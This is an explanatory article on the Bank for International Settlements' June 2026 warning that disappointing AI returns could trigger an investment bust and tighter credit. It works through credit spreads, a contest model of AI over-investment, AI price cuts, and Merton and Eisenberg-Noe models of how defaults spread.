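# How an AI investment bust could spread to credit markets: the BIS warning of June 2026

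## What the BIS warned of in June 2026

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is a bank for central banks, founded in 1930 and owned by 63 of them, whose countries together produce about 95% of world GDP. It provides banking services to these members, hosts their meetings, and studies risks to price stability and the financial system. Each year it publishes an economic report with its assessment of the world economy and non-binding advice to policymakers.

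The BIS published its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) on 28 June. In Chapter I, *Progress and peril* (2026), it warns that if AI earns less than investors hope, financing could dry up and the boom in AI spending could collapse. Suppliers that borrowed during the boom might then be unable to pay their debts, and lenders might turn cautious even towards companies that have nothing to do with AI. The warning fills a few pages of the chapter, which also covers tariffs, an oil shock and public debt.

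### Loans, bonds and spreads

Suppose a company that installs cooling systems in data centres needs $100 million for five years. It could borrow from a bank. It could also sell bonds, which divide the debt into pieces that investors can resell to one another. Or it could use private credit, where an investment fund lends the money directly and usually keeps the loan for its full term.

A company that borrows pays roughly the rate a near-riskless borrower such as the US government would pay, plus extra for the chance that the company fails. That extra is the credit spread. If the government pays 4% and the company pays 6%, the spread is 2 percentage points, or 200 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the company pays $6 million a year in interest on a $100 million debt.

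A company defaults when it misses a payment or seriously breaks its contract with its lenders. The lenders rarely lose everything, because they have a claim on what the company owns. The spread they need to break even is roughly p × (1 − R), where p is the yearly chance of default and R is the share of their money they get back after a default. If they expect to recover 40%, a spread of 2% covers a default chance of about 3.3% a year. Lenders want to do better than break even, so they normally expect a lower chance of default than that.

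Now suppose the company's biggest customer cuts its orders, and investors start to demand 8%. If the company sold bonds at a fixed 6%, it still pays $6 million a year for now. The bondholders take the loss, because a new five-year bond paying 6% would drop to about $92 for every $100 owed. The company's interest bill rises to $8 million a year when the debt falls due and it has to borrow again to repay it. If nobody will lend at any interest rate, the company may default even though it is still profitable. Economists call it a credit freeze when many sound companies cannot borrow at the same time.

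### From AI returns to other companies' credit

The five largest hyperscalers, the cloud and data-centre companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, were on course to put over a trillion dollars of capital expenditure (capex) into AI in 2025 and 2026. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. The BIS observed that these commitments were outpacing the companies' earnings and free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), and that some of the companies were borrowing to fill the gap. Part of this spending was still only planned in June, since the 2026 figures came from earnings calls and press releases.

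The BIS used a model to examine what could happen if returns on AI investment disappoint. In the model, firms spend too much because they are racing for a market that only a few can win. In the bad case, which assumes a 50% drop in productivity and a partial withdrawal of financing, the AI sector as a whole loses money. Because these shocks are assumptions, the model can be used to estimate how much damage a disappointment would do, but not how likely one is.

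Disappointment "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing", the BIS wrote, and turn the boom into "a protracted investment bust", meaning a sharp and lasting fall in capex. There is some historical support for this warning. The BIS stated as fact that the canal, railway, electrification and dotcom booms all ended with a reversal in investment and a recession. Shortages of electricity, advanced chips or grid equipment might also hold back spending. The BIS thought such shortages could make a later disappointment worse, because firms respond to them by locking in future capacity with long contracts.

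For suppliers, it matters little why capex falls. If hyperscalers slow or stop their spending, the BIS warned, "many borrowers across the supply chain could struggle" to replace the revenue and service their debt. The cooling company above is one such borrower. The BIS also stated as fact that engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contractors, the firms that build data centres and their power supply, have comparatively weak balance sheets, but it gave no figure. Its debt data pool 43 infrastructure providers, from power and cooling firms to neoclouds (younger companies that rent out AI computing power), and don't show the contractors separately. Outsiders also have trouble seeing who would lose what, partly because of circular financing, in which a supplier takes a stake in a customer that commits to buy from it.

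Next, lenders reassess the risk. The BIS reported that this had already begun "somewhat", based on the price of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default. But it averaged these prices over 14 large companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all rated BBB or better and therefore investment grade, the safer class of borrower. The movement since January 2025 fits on a chart that runs from minus 20 to plus 20 basis points. For the cooling company, 20 basis points would mean $200,000 a year on its $100 million. So there was evidence that investors had become a little warier of the strongest AI borrowers, but the chain depends on the weakest ones.

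In the BIS's account, the trouble could reach a furniture maker or a chain of clinics mostly through share prices. A sharp fall in shares "could prompt a reassessment of corporate credit risk" in general, and a footnote gives the mechanism. If the cooling company has assets worth $150 million and debt of $100 million, its net worth, which protects its lenders, is $50 million. If investors then mark the assets down by a fifth, to $120 million, its net worth falls to $20 million and default becomes more likely, even though its debt hasn't changed.

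As evidence, the BIS plotted monthly returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, against US corporate bond spreads from January 1997 to May 2026. When shares fell, spreads tended to rise. The relationship was stronger for high-yield (or junk) bonds, which riskier companies issue. This does not show that falling shares caused spreads to rise, since bad news about the economy would move both at once. The old correlation might also overstate the damage, because the 30 largest companies made up 56% of the index by March 2026, and a slump in a few technology giants could pull it down without affecting the furniture maker's net worth. The BIS also considered another way a crash could affect such companies. Households own more shares than they used to, relative to both wealth and income, and might cut their spending after a crash.

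The BIS noted that shares and corporate bonds rarely fall sharply at the same time. It named two precedents, the 2008 financial crisis and the March 2020 market panic, and wrote that a repricing of risk now "has the potential to be similarly disruptive" by setting off a credit freeze. This is the closest the chapter comes to the comparison that Constantin (2026) put in the headline of *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*.

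The BIS turned last to private credit, where some of what it described had already happened. Small investors were asking for their money back from funds that lend directly to companies, and some funds were selling assets to pay them, although their contracts did not oblige them to. The BIS warned that a larger shock "could trigger a more widespread credit crunch" and that the damage could reach banks, but these remained possibilities. It thought the effect on the wider economy could be substantial because the smaller companies that depend on such funds employ many people.

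The BIS put no probability on any of this. The chance of the whole sequence falls quickly with each added step, because it is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If, purely for illustration, each of the six steps (disappointing returns, lost financing, falling capex, struggling suppliers, warier lenders, tighter credit for everyone else) had a 70% chance once the one before it had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 12%. That figure covers only this path, and credit could also tighten without any disappointment over AI.

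### Higher interest rates as a second trigger

AI investment was one of four "pressure points" in the chapter, alongside inflation, financial vulnerabilities and public finances. Inflation came first. War in Iran from late February 2026 had closed the Strait of Hormuz and removed more than 10 million barrels of oil a day from the market, about 13% of normal supply, according to the BIS. Global inflation had risen by half a percentage point. Traders who had expected central banks to cut or hold interest rates now expected increases in the United States, the euro area, the United Kingdom and Canada.

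Among the BIS's pressure points, inflation or an AI disappointment could start the trouble, and financial vulnerabilities, such as expensive shares and opaque lending, would make it bigger. Strained public finances would then leave governments "with less room to respond", according to the BIS press release *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026).

Higher interest rates can have the same effect as disappointing returns because they reduce today's value of distant profits. At a rate of 4%, $100 of profit ten years from now is worth about $68 today. At 5.5% it is worth about $59. Shares in AI companies depend heavily on distant profits, so they could fall steeply even if every forecast about AI proved correct. The fall would then spread through net worth and credit spreads in the same way. Higher rates would also affect borrowers directly, because most loans from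 banks and private credit funds carry a floating rate that rises with the central bank's. In *Strengthening foundations for the future*, a speech given on the day of publication, the BIS's general manager, Hernández de Cos (2026), said that "AI disappointment or higher interest rates" could set off a sudden repricing of credit risk.

The two are also linked. The BIS noted that demand for computing power was already pushing up electricity prices and input costs, which could affect inflation. A continued boom could therefore help bring on the rate increases that end it. That kind of bust might well be harder to cushion. If an AI bust simply weakened demand, central banks could probably cut rates to help borrowers. They would have much less freedom to do so if they had raised rates to fight inflation.

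Chapter II, the BIS's *High public debt and shifting financial markets* (2026), is about government debt and the hedge funds that trade it, not AI credit. The BIS estimated the chance of stress on the scale of 2008 within three months at about 3.8% when public debt is high relative to GDP, against 0.3% when it is low. This estimate concerns the market for US Treasury bonds and is not part of the AI warning.

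The phrase "cascading defaults" does not appear in the main text of Chapter I, in Chapter II, in the press release or in the general manager's speech. The main text of Chapter I uses "cascading" once, about energy and input costs working their way through supply chains. Chapter II mentions fire sales (forced sales at depressed prices), but by funds that hold government bonds. In a cascade, one company's default causes the next company's default. The BIS instead described many AI suppliers losing the same customers at the same time, which could be very bad even if none of them brought down another.

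### The calmer Bulletin of January 2026

Three BIS economists had been less worried about the same boom earlier that year. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) wrote in *Financing the AI boom*, a staff Bulletin dated 7 January, that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate".

They put the boom's size in perspective. US spending on data centres and chip factories had reached about 1% of GDP by mid-2025, similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the rise in technology investment during the dotcom years. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large relative to GDP. Private credit funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies, but this was just under 8% of their outstanding loans, and only about 5% at the average fund.

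Aldasoro and colleagues had already given much of the June warning. They wrote that more debt could amplify shocks, that some deals might hide debt by moving it off balance sheets, and that missed expectations could cause sharp falls in both shares and bonds. They also found that private credit funds charged AI companies almost the same spread as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1, even though shareholders were paying prices that implied outsized profits. They reasoned that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. The size of a boom also looks like a poor guide to the harm that follows, because the dotcom boom was among the smaller ones they compared but preceded the largest contraction.

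By June the BIS had added to its evidence the model of the investment race, the movement in default insurance, a count of circular deals up to April 2026 and the withdrawals from lending funds. Chapter I plots each boom as a multiple of its starting point and no longer compares it with GDP. The AI line tracks the hyperscalers' capex since 2023, whereas the dotcom line tracks information technology investment across the whole US private sector. A handful of companies can triple their spending far more easily than a country can, so this chart does not overturn the January finding that the boom was modest in size.

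The BIS put the AI and information technology sectors together at about 15% of direct lending funds' portfolios, citing the January Bulletin. The "almost 8%" in that Bulletin covers a narrower group of companies, so the two figures do not show that the share doubled within six months.

The "moderate" verdict came from Aldasoro and colleagues, who published under their own names with a notice that their views were not necessarily those of the BIS. The annual report is the BIS's own, although it carries a notice that the member central banks may not share its views. The June chapter gives no overall grade to compare with "moderate". It would therefore also be imprecise to say that the BIS raised its verdict from moderate to severe.

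The tone did change. The phrases "investment bust" and "credit freeze" appear in the June text but not in the January one. Hernández de Cos used milder language in his speech, asking his audience to "balance optimism with caution".

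## Why competing firms may over-invest: the BIS model

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the BIS, developed the model behind its warning. The BIS drew on the model in its June annual report and released the full paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), on 14 July. Rungcharoenkitkul treats the boom as a contest between firms for a few dominant positions in the AI market. A firm that invests more has a better chance of winning one of these positions, but each firm decides how much to invest without considering how its gain harms the others.

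### A textbook contest

A simpler contest from economics textbooks shows how this works. The round numbers used here are illustrative and unrelated to the BIS calibration.

Five equal firms compete for a prize of $2 trillion, which is what the winner will earn before subtracting its investment. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the five spend, and the losers get nothing back. If firm i spends xᵢ and all the firms together spend X, its expected profit on a prize V is

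V × xᵢ / X − xᵢ

The firm keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by one dollar, which happens when V × (X − xᵢ) / X² = 1. With n equal firms, each spends V × (n − 1) / n², and total spending is V × (n − 1) / n. With five firms and a $2 trillion prize, each firm spends $320 billion and the total is $1.6 trillion, which leaves a combined surplus of $0.4 trillion.

If one firm invests another $10 billion, its chance of winning rises from 20% to about 20.5%, which is worth about $9.9 billion to it. That gain comes entirely from its four rivals, which lose about $2.5 billion each. The prize does not grow, so the five firms together are $10 billion worse off. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it.

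The firms would all be better off if they agreed to spend half as much. Each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and together they would save $800 billion. But a firm that broke the agreement and went back to spending $320 billion would raise its chance to one in three and its expected profit from $240 billion to about $347 billion. Every firm would have this incentive, so the agreement would be hard to keep even if competition law allowed it.

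If the prize turns out to be only $1 trillion after the firms have spent their money, the surplus of $0.4 trillion becomes a loss of $0.6 trillion. Even a 20% fall in the prize would wipe out the surplus. The loss also grows with the boom. Had the firms expected $4 trillion, they would have spent $3.2 trillion and lost $1.2 trillion if the prize halved.

Firms also lose money because they commit to spending before they know how large the prize is. If they knew in advance that it was $1 trillion, they would spend $0.8 trillion and keep $0.2 trillion. Waiting would solve this, but a firm that waits alone may lose the race. The Economist described the same dilemma in an article that The Nightly ran in Australia as *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill*. It said that firms that spend slowly and cautiously "may as well not bother to spend at all."

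### The calibrated model

In the textbook contest, spending only decides who gets the prize, so nearly all of it is wasted from society's point of view. Spending on data centres also produces something people use. Rungcharoenkitkul therefore compared the firms' investment with the efficient level, at which another dollar of investment would bring society one dollar of benefit. In the model, firms can also borrow and take stakes in one another.

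Using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, Rungcharoenkitkul found that investment was about 1.5 times the efficient level, and called this baseline conservative. At that ratio, a third of the investment is excess. If customers respond less to lower prices, investment rises to about three times the efficient level, and two thirds of it is excess.

Elasticity makes such a difference because it determines how much of a new data centre's income is new income for the industry. If firms add 10% to the world's computing capacity and can sell it all by lowering prices 5%, the industry's revenue grows by about 4.5%. If they have to lower prices by 9%, revenue barely grows, and almost everything the new data centres earn is income the old ones lose.

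Rungcharoenkitkul also found that larger booms end in deeper busts and that a rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. Debt adds to the losses, partly because specialised AI hardware would sell cheaply in a bust. One firm's failure could also spread to others. According to the paper, only "a strong realisation of the technology's productivity" can sustain the boom.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) also finds that excessive investment makes both booms and busts larger. It uses a quite different model, in which a technology spreads through a network and demand follows hype and reputation. Under some settings, the market in that model approaches a steady state, so a bust is not inevitable.

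Graph 11.B in the BIS's annual report uses Rungcharoenkitkul's model. The horizontal axis shows the capex that firms commit between 2025 and 2030, ranging from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. The vertical axis shows the sector's "net economic surplus", which the BIS defines as revenue minus capex and debt service. The BIS also marked a projection of $3–4 trillion by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who has an interest in high spending.

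The graph has one line for "AI delivers", where the firms earn their full revenue, and one for "AI disappoints", with the 50% fall in productivity and the partial loss of financing. In the second case, some partnerships between hyperscalers and AI labs dissolve, and borrowers have to sell assets cheaply. The surplus shrinks as competition drives capex up, and can turn negative if AI disappoints. Since the BIS applied both shocks at once, the graph doesn't show how much of the damage is due to each, though in the textbook contest weak returns alone were enough to cause damage.

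The model's finding that competing firms over-invest seems much more reliable than its estimate of how much. The BIS wrote that it calibrated the model partly on evidence from earlier technology booms, and the four booms it names in the same chapter all ended in a recession. If the evidence omits technologies that attracted heavy investment and then paid off without a bust, the model will be biased towards a bad outcome. The elasticity of demand for AI is also hard to estimate while products and prices change every few months, and the choice of value can double the estimate of over-investment.

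### How returns can disappoint while AI improves

The firms' lenders care about how much money the data centres bring in. That can fall short even if every new AI model is better than the last, so a 50% fall in productivity need not mean that AI has stopped working well.

Falling prices are one reason. AI labs charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported, citing the payments company Ramp, that the effective price firms pay for tokens had fallen 41% since March. Customers would have to use about 70% more tokens for the labs' revenue to stay the same. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) pointed out in October that there is no single price for all AI use, but two public indexes had declined.

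Some cuts were much steeper. On 30 July, five weeks after announcing its small model GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI lowered the model's price by 80%, from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens. Woolf (2026) noticed in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that, at its old price, Luna would have lost to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. OpenAI now needs five times as much use of Luna to bring in the same revenue.

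Technical progress itself pushes prices down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests falls five- to tenfold a year. Other estimates it cites range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. At a tenfold annual fall, work that costs a customer $100 today would cost $10 next year. The average price customers pay falls more slowly because they move to better, more expensive models.

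Lower costs don't necessarily raise the firms' profits. If only one lab had found a cheaper way to run its models, it could keep its old price and earn more on each sale. When all the labs find similar savings, competition passes most of them on to customers. Data centre owners have a further problem, because they bought their chips at last year's prices but sell the output at this year's. Better software lets the same chips produce more tokens, so the owners can still make money, but only if use grows fast enough to keep the chips busy. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the raw computing power of the chips.

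So far, use seems to have kept up. In a November 2026 entry in the same list, Epoch AI wrote that demand for AI chips continued to outstrip supply. The price war has mainly affected the labs. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, says that labs have to compete aggressively on price, while the companies that own the infrastructure earn revenue whichever model wins. This protects the infrastructure owners only while the labs can pay their bills.

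Weak returns and a loss of financing could easily occur together, as they do in the BIS scenario. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that Western firms rely largely on investors' confidence to finance their data centres. If demand fell short of expectations, investors would pull back and force the firms to cut capacity just as competition, including from cheap Chinese systems, was intensifying.

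The BIS also described a much slower way for AI returns to disappoint, in which automation reduces consumer demand. As machines take over more work, income moves from workers, who spend most of it on goods and services, to the owners of capital, who invest more of it in further AI. Eventually too few people can afford what the automated firms produce, and further automation stops being profitable. In the BIS simulation, growth first rises and later drops below its historical trend. This happens over decades, so it would be unlikely to trigger a bust in the next few years.

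### Shortages and long contracts

Shortages of chips and electricity may curb over-investment by limiting how many data centres firms can build, but they also push firms into the long contracts that worried the BIS.

Chips and electricity are both scarce. Most advanced AI chips depend on a few production lines of the Taiwanese company TSMC. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites a March 2026 analysis in which AI chips took 9% of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced processes in 2025 and were on course for 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025.

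Suppose a firm sees an even chance that it will need another data centre in 2029. If it could get one within a year, it would wait until 2028 to see whether it needed it. But if the queue for power and chips is three years long, it has to sign a contract in 2026 or go without. If the contract costs $10 billion and the data centre would bring in $25 billion if needed and nothing otherwise, signing has an expected profit of $2.5 billion. There is still an even chance that the firm will owe $10 billion for a data centre it doesn't need. Its competitors are making the same bet on the same market, so if it is wrong, they will probably be wrong in the same year.

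As of March 2026, Microsoft had committed to $196.6 billion in leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The leases start at various dates up to Microsoft's 2031 financial year.

Firms in a race are also tempted to reserve capacity so that rivals can't have it. Those that sign contracts during a shortage tend to pay higher prices. Silicon Continent reported that rental prices were rising even for an older generation of AI chips. A firm that locks in those prices for ten years could still be paying them long after the shortage has ended.

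If TSMC can make only a limited number of chips, hyperscalers bidding against each other raise the price of chips more than the number produced. They then build fewer surplus data centres for the same spending.

### Do only a few firms win?

Firms compete fiercely because they expect few winners, and the textbook contest can show how much the number of winners matters. In 1996 the economists Derek Clark and Christian Riis extended the contest to several prizes, in a paper that *The AI investment race* cites. The table applies their version to the earlier example. The five firms still compete for a total of $2 trillion, but it is now split into equal prizes, and no firm can win more than one.

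| Number of winners | Total spending | Surplus if the prizes hold | Surplus if the prizes halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.60 trillion | $0.40 trillion | −$0.60 trillion |
| 2 | $1.35 trillion | $0.65 trillion | −$0.35 trillion |
| 3 | $1.04 trillion | $0.96 trillion | −$0.04 trillion |
| 4 | $0.64 trillion | $1.36 trillion | $0.36 trillion |

If the prizes are halved, the firms nearly break even with three winners and still make money with four. So much of the danger in this example comes from assuming a single winner.

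Some parts of the AI market are like that. SUERF's *Unpacking the AI supply chain market structure and policy implications* puts Nvidia's share of the market for specialised AI chips at over 90%. But Nvidia sells to the firms in this race, and its dominance mostly raises their costs. The research organisation RAND has modelled what it calls a decisive economic advantage, a possible future in which better AI brings in more business, which pays for still better AI, until nobody else can catch up. The competitors in RAND's model, however, are blocs rather than companies in the same market.

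Leads among the labs have been short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier. A lab that stopped improving its models would therefore soon compete with nearly free ones. *The warring states period frontier labs edition* describes a market that has gone from an apparent duopoly to a "fluid oligopoly" with pressure on margins, and predicts that the lead will stay contested unless one lab gets AI to improve itself decisively. Funcas compares the industry to cloud computing, where several companies can succeed, but only if they can afford massive investment.

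This evidence weakens the assumption that the market is winner-take-most, but the investment may still be unsafe. The BIS wrote that the race may be partly driven by the *perception* that only a few will dominate, and firms base their spending on what they believe. If they spend as though one firm will take the whole market, and five end up selling much the same product, a price war will keep them from earning the monopoly profits they expected. That might be worse for lenders than a true winner-take-most market, in which at least the winner could comfortably repay its debts.

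### Losses for investors, gains for customers

Lower AI prices hurt the firms that sell AI and help their customers. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reports that Google cut the price of its entry-level subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June. Google therefore lost $3 a month from each existing subscriber, who saved the same amount.

The same applies to the $2 trillion prize. If it halves because competition drives down prices, customers keep the other $1 trillion. Investors lose $0.6 trillion, but society is $0.4 trillion ahead. If it halves because AI turns out to be less useful than the firms expected, nobody gets that $1 trillion and society is $0.6 trillion poorer. The surplus in Graph 11.B is revenue minus costs, so it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. A negative value therefore doesn't mean the boom did more harm than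 good.

Whether firms invest more than is good for society depends heavily on such gains. Economists often argue that companies do too little research because other people get most of the benefit from new ideas, whereas a race pushes firms to invest too much. Rungcharoenkitkul's figure of 1.5 is an estimate of the balance between benefits and costs, and large enough benefits to others could reduce or eliminate the excess.

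An AI investment boom could be very good for society and still bankrupt some of the firms that funded it. Hyperscalers and labs repay their loans out of revenue, so the time their customers save doesn't help them repay lenders unless it brings in revenue.

### The case for the spending

In a passage of the paper quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, Rungcharoenkitkul calls potential demand for AI services "clearly vast" and accepts that it could justify a substantial expansion of computing power. The argument about excess investment applies only "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions".

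Wachter and Wachter infer what firms know from how much they spend. They estimate that capital spending by the five hyperscalers, which was $155 billion in 2022, could reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. They assume that firms invest until the last dollar only just pays for itself, and ask how productive AI would have to become to justify that much spending. In their basic model, the capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity, so a surge in investment suggests that firms expect productivity to jump. They estimate that the expected jump is a factor of about 2.7.

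A single jump of that size would add about 5 percentage points to the growth of the US economy by 2030. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the gain could reach 58 points if further jumps of the same size follow. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years. If Acemoglu is right, the hyperscalers are badly wrong. Wachter and Wachter write that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending.

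Their calculation shows what the firms must believe for their spending to make sense. Those beliefs are some evidence of a coming productivity jump, since the firms can see their own order books and unreleased models. But the calculation rests on assumptions about market power and the chance of further jumps, as Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out. It also leaves out competition between the firms. In the textbook contest, every firm is rational and expects to make $80 billion, yet together they spend four fifths of the prize. Heavy spending could therefore reflect either an expected productivity jump or competition. If Rungcharoenkitkul's ratio of 1.5 held, and there had been no excess before the boom, the same investment would imply a productivity jump of only about 1.8.

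Sales figures are more direct evidence than the firms' own plans. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion in a single quarter as one reason it is hard to call the boom a fantasy. But much of that revenue is the hyperscalers' capex, so it can't show that the capex will pay off. Spending by the labs is closer to the final customer. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, although labs can also pay for computing with investors' money.

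Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They see solid support for the largest public infrastructure companies, which have high revenue and margins, and much less for speculative data-centre projects, highly valued private labs and firms that sell AI applications at a thin profit. On that view, the hyperscalers could overspend heavily and still repay their debts, while a developer that had borrowed to build for them might fail after one cancelled contract.

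## How losses spread from one borrower to others in theory

When a developer fails, its owners and lenders take the first loss. Economists have described how the damage can then spread to other companies through share prices, unpaid bills, forced sales, and the caution of lenders and shoppers. Each channel works only under certain conditions, some of which an AI bust would meet better than others.

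### Share prices and the risk of default

The BIS argued that when a company's value falls, its net worth shrinks and default becomes more likely. The economist Robert Merton formalized this link in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974).

Merton imagined a company with a single debt that falls due on a fixed date. Until then, the value of the company's assets moves at random. If the assets are worth more than the debt on the due date, the shareholders repay the lenders and keep the rest. If the assets are worth less, the shareholders walk away and the lenders take over the company.

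Suppose the debt falls due in a year and nobody expects the assets to grow in the meantime. Their volatility, the standard deviation of their yearly return, is 25%. If V is the value of the assets, D the debt and σ the volatility, the probability of default is

N(−[ln(V / D) − σ² / 2] / σ)

where N is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point.

With assets of 100 and a debt of 60, the term in square brackets is 0.48, or 1.92 times the volatility. The company therefore defaults only if its assets fall short of expectations by at least 1.92 standard deviations, which has about a 3% chance of happening. If the assets fall to 75, the margin shrinks to 0.77 standard deviations and the chance of default rises to about 22%, even though the debt hasn't changed. If lenders expect to recover 40% after a default, the spread they need to break even rises from under 2 percentage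 points to about 15. Multiplying the chance of default by the share lost gives only 13 points, which is too low because borrowers that default don't pay the full spread either.

The effect depends heavily on how much the company has borrowed:

| Debt | Chance of default with assets of 100 | Chance of default with assets of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | almost zero | almost zero |
| 40 | 0.02% | 0.8% |
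| 60 | 3% | 22% |
| 70 | 10% | 44% |

A crash that barely affects lenders to a cash-rich hyperscaler could therefore be very dangerous for lenders to a contractor with a weak balance sheet. Crashes also tend to make prices more volatile. At a volatility of 40%, the company with assets of 75 and debt of 60 would have a 36% chance of default.

The fall from 100 to 75 is in the value of the whole company. The share price would fall much further, by about 58% in Merton's model with an interest rate of zero, because shareholders own only what is left after the debt. A 25% fall in the share price would correspond to a fall of only about 10% in the whole company's value, and would raise the chance of default from 3% to about 7%.

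The reason the shares fell also matters. They may fall because investors expect lower profits, which would leave the company with less money to repay its debt. They may also fall because investors demand a higher return, as they do when interest rates rise, and then the company may earn just as much as before. The calculation treats both cases alike because it assumes no growth after the fall. It probably overstates the danger in the second case, at least for a company that doesn't need to refinance soon.

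Real companies have many debts with different due dates, and they usually default when they run out of cash. Young Ho Eom, Jean Helwege and Jing-zhi Huang tested Merton's model on US corporate bonds in *Structural Models of Corporate Bond Pricing* (2004) and found that its predicted spreads were too low on average. The model is therefore a better guide to which companies a crash endangers than to their exact chance of default.

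### Unpaid bills

A company can also fail because its customers do. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001), Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe worked out who ends up paying whom after such a failure. In their model, a company pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it hands over everything it has, and its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims. Company i therefore pays

pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, eᵢ + rᵢ)

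where Lᵢ is the total it owes, eᵢ is its own cash and rᵢ is the money it receives from companies that owe it something.

Suppose an AI lab owes a neocloud 100 and pays only 40. The neocloud has 20 in other cash and owes its lenders 90. It can pay them 60, so they lose 30. Had the lab paid in full, the neocloud would have had 120, and its owners would have kept 30 after repaying the lenders. The owners and lenders therefore each absorb half of the missing 60.

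Payments are harder to calculate when companies owe one another money in a loop, because what each can pay depends on what the others pay. Eisenberg and Noe first assume that everyone pays in full. They then check which companies can't, recalculate with the lower payments, and repeat until no more companies fail. In the example, the lab fails in the first round and the neocloud in the second, and the process ends there if the lenders can bear their loss. A company that fails in a later round would have survived if the others had paid in full, so the method also shows which companies are most exposed to missed payments by others.

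Losses in this model pass from one party to another without increasing. The lab paid 60 too little, and the neocloud's owners and lenders together lost exactly 60. A real bankruptcy can destroy more, since lawyers charge fees and customers leave. If the fees and lost business used up a quarter of the neocloud's remaining money, its lenders would receive 45 and lose half of what they lent.

The loss can also be smaller, because the neocloud still has its chips. If it can rent them to another customer for 30, it has 90 and repays its lenders in full. Its chances of doing so depend on why the lab failed. If a rival took the failed lab's users, that rival will need more computing power, but if demand for AI has disappointed everywhere, the chips may well stand idle.

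In a network analysis of the AI sector, Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* found that stress in one firm could spread to others through chains of financial exposures, and that this was more likely in a concentrated network. The analysis concerns the circular links within the sector, so it doesn't show how losses would reach borrowers outside it, such as a furniture maker.

A customer's default does more damage when the neocloud has few other customers. Suppose the neocloud has five customers that owe it 20 each instead of one that owes it 100. If one of the five pays only 40% of its bill, the neocloud is short by 12. It still has 108, so it can repay its lenders with 18 to spare. Its owners lose some money, but the neocloud survives a default that sank it when it had a single customer. Concentration is also dangerous when many neoclouds share a customer, because ten that all depend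 on the same lab could all fail in the same week.

Having more customers helps much less if they all get into trouble together. If all five labs pay only 40%, the neocloud receives 40 and its lenders lose 30, as before. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found something similar for banks in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), which *The AI investment race* cites. A dense web of debts makes the system safer when shocks are small, because many creditors each absorb a little, but it spreads failure widely when a shock is large enough. A general disappointment over AI would probably be closer to a large shock than to a small one such as the failure of one badly run lab.

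AI companies have many investment and trading links with one another. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found 972 investment relationships between 2021 and 2025 within a list of 1,246 AI companies. Deals with at least one AI investor made up about 55% of the value of investment in AI companies. In 16% of the deals between AI companies, the investor and the target also traded with each other. These deals were about four and a half times as large, on average, as the others, and made up 46% of the value of deals between AI companies. In most of these relationships, the supplier invested in its customer.

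These percentages overstate how much money AI companies put into one another. Frost and colleagues counted the full value of a deal even if other investors supplied most of the money, because they could not see how much each investor paid. They also counted a relationship as circular if the two companies traded at any time in the five years, whether or not the investment and the purchase were related.

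A supplier that invests in its customer can lose both its stake and its future orders if the customer fails. But shares, unlike loans, carry no promise of repayment, so a fall in their value doesn't by itself cause a default. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust enforcement can deflate the AI bubble before the public pays* reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet had about $28.7 billion in similar gains. Neither company had sold the shares behind these gains. If the shares lost that value, Amazon and Alphabet would report lower earnings, but the loss itself wouldn't require them to pay anyone.

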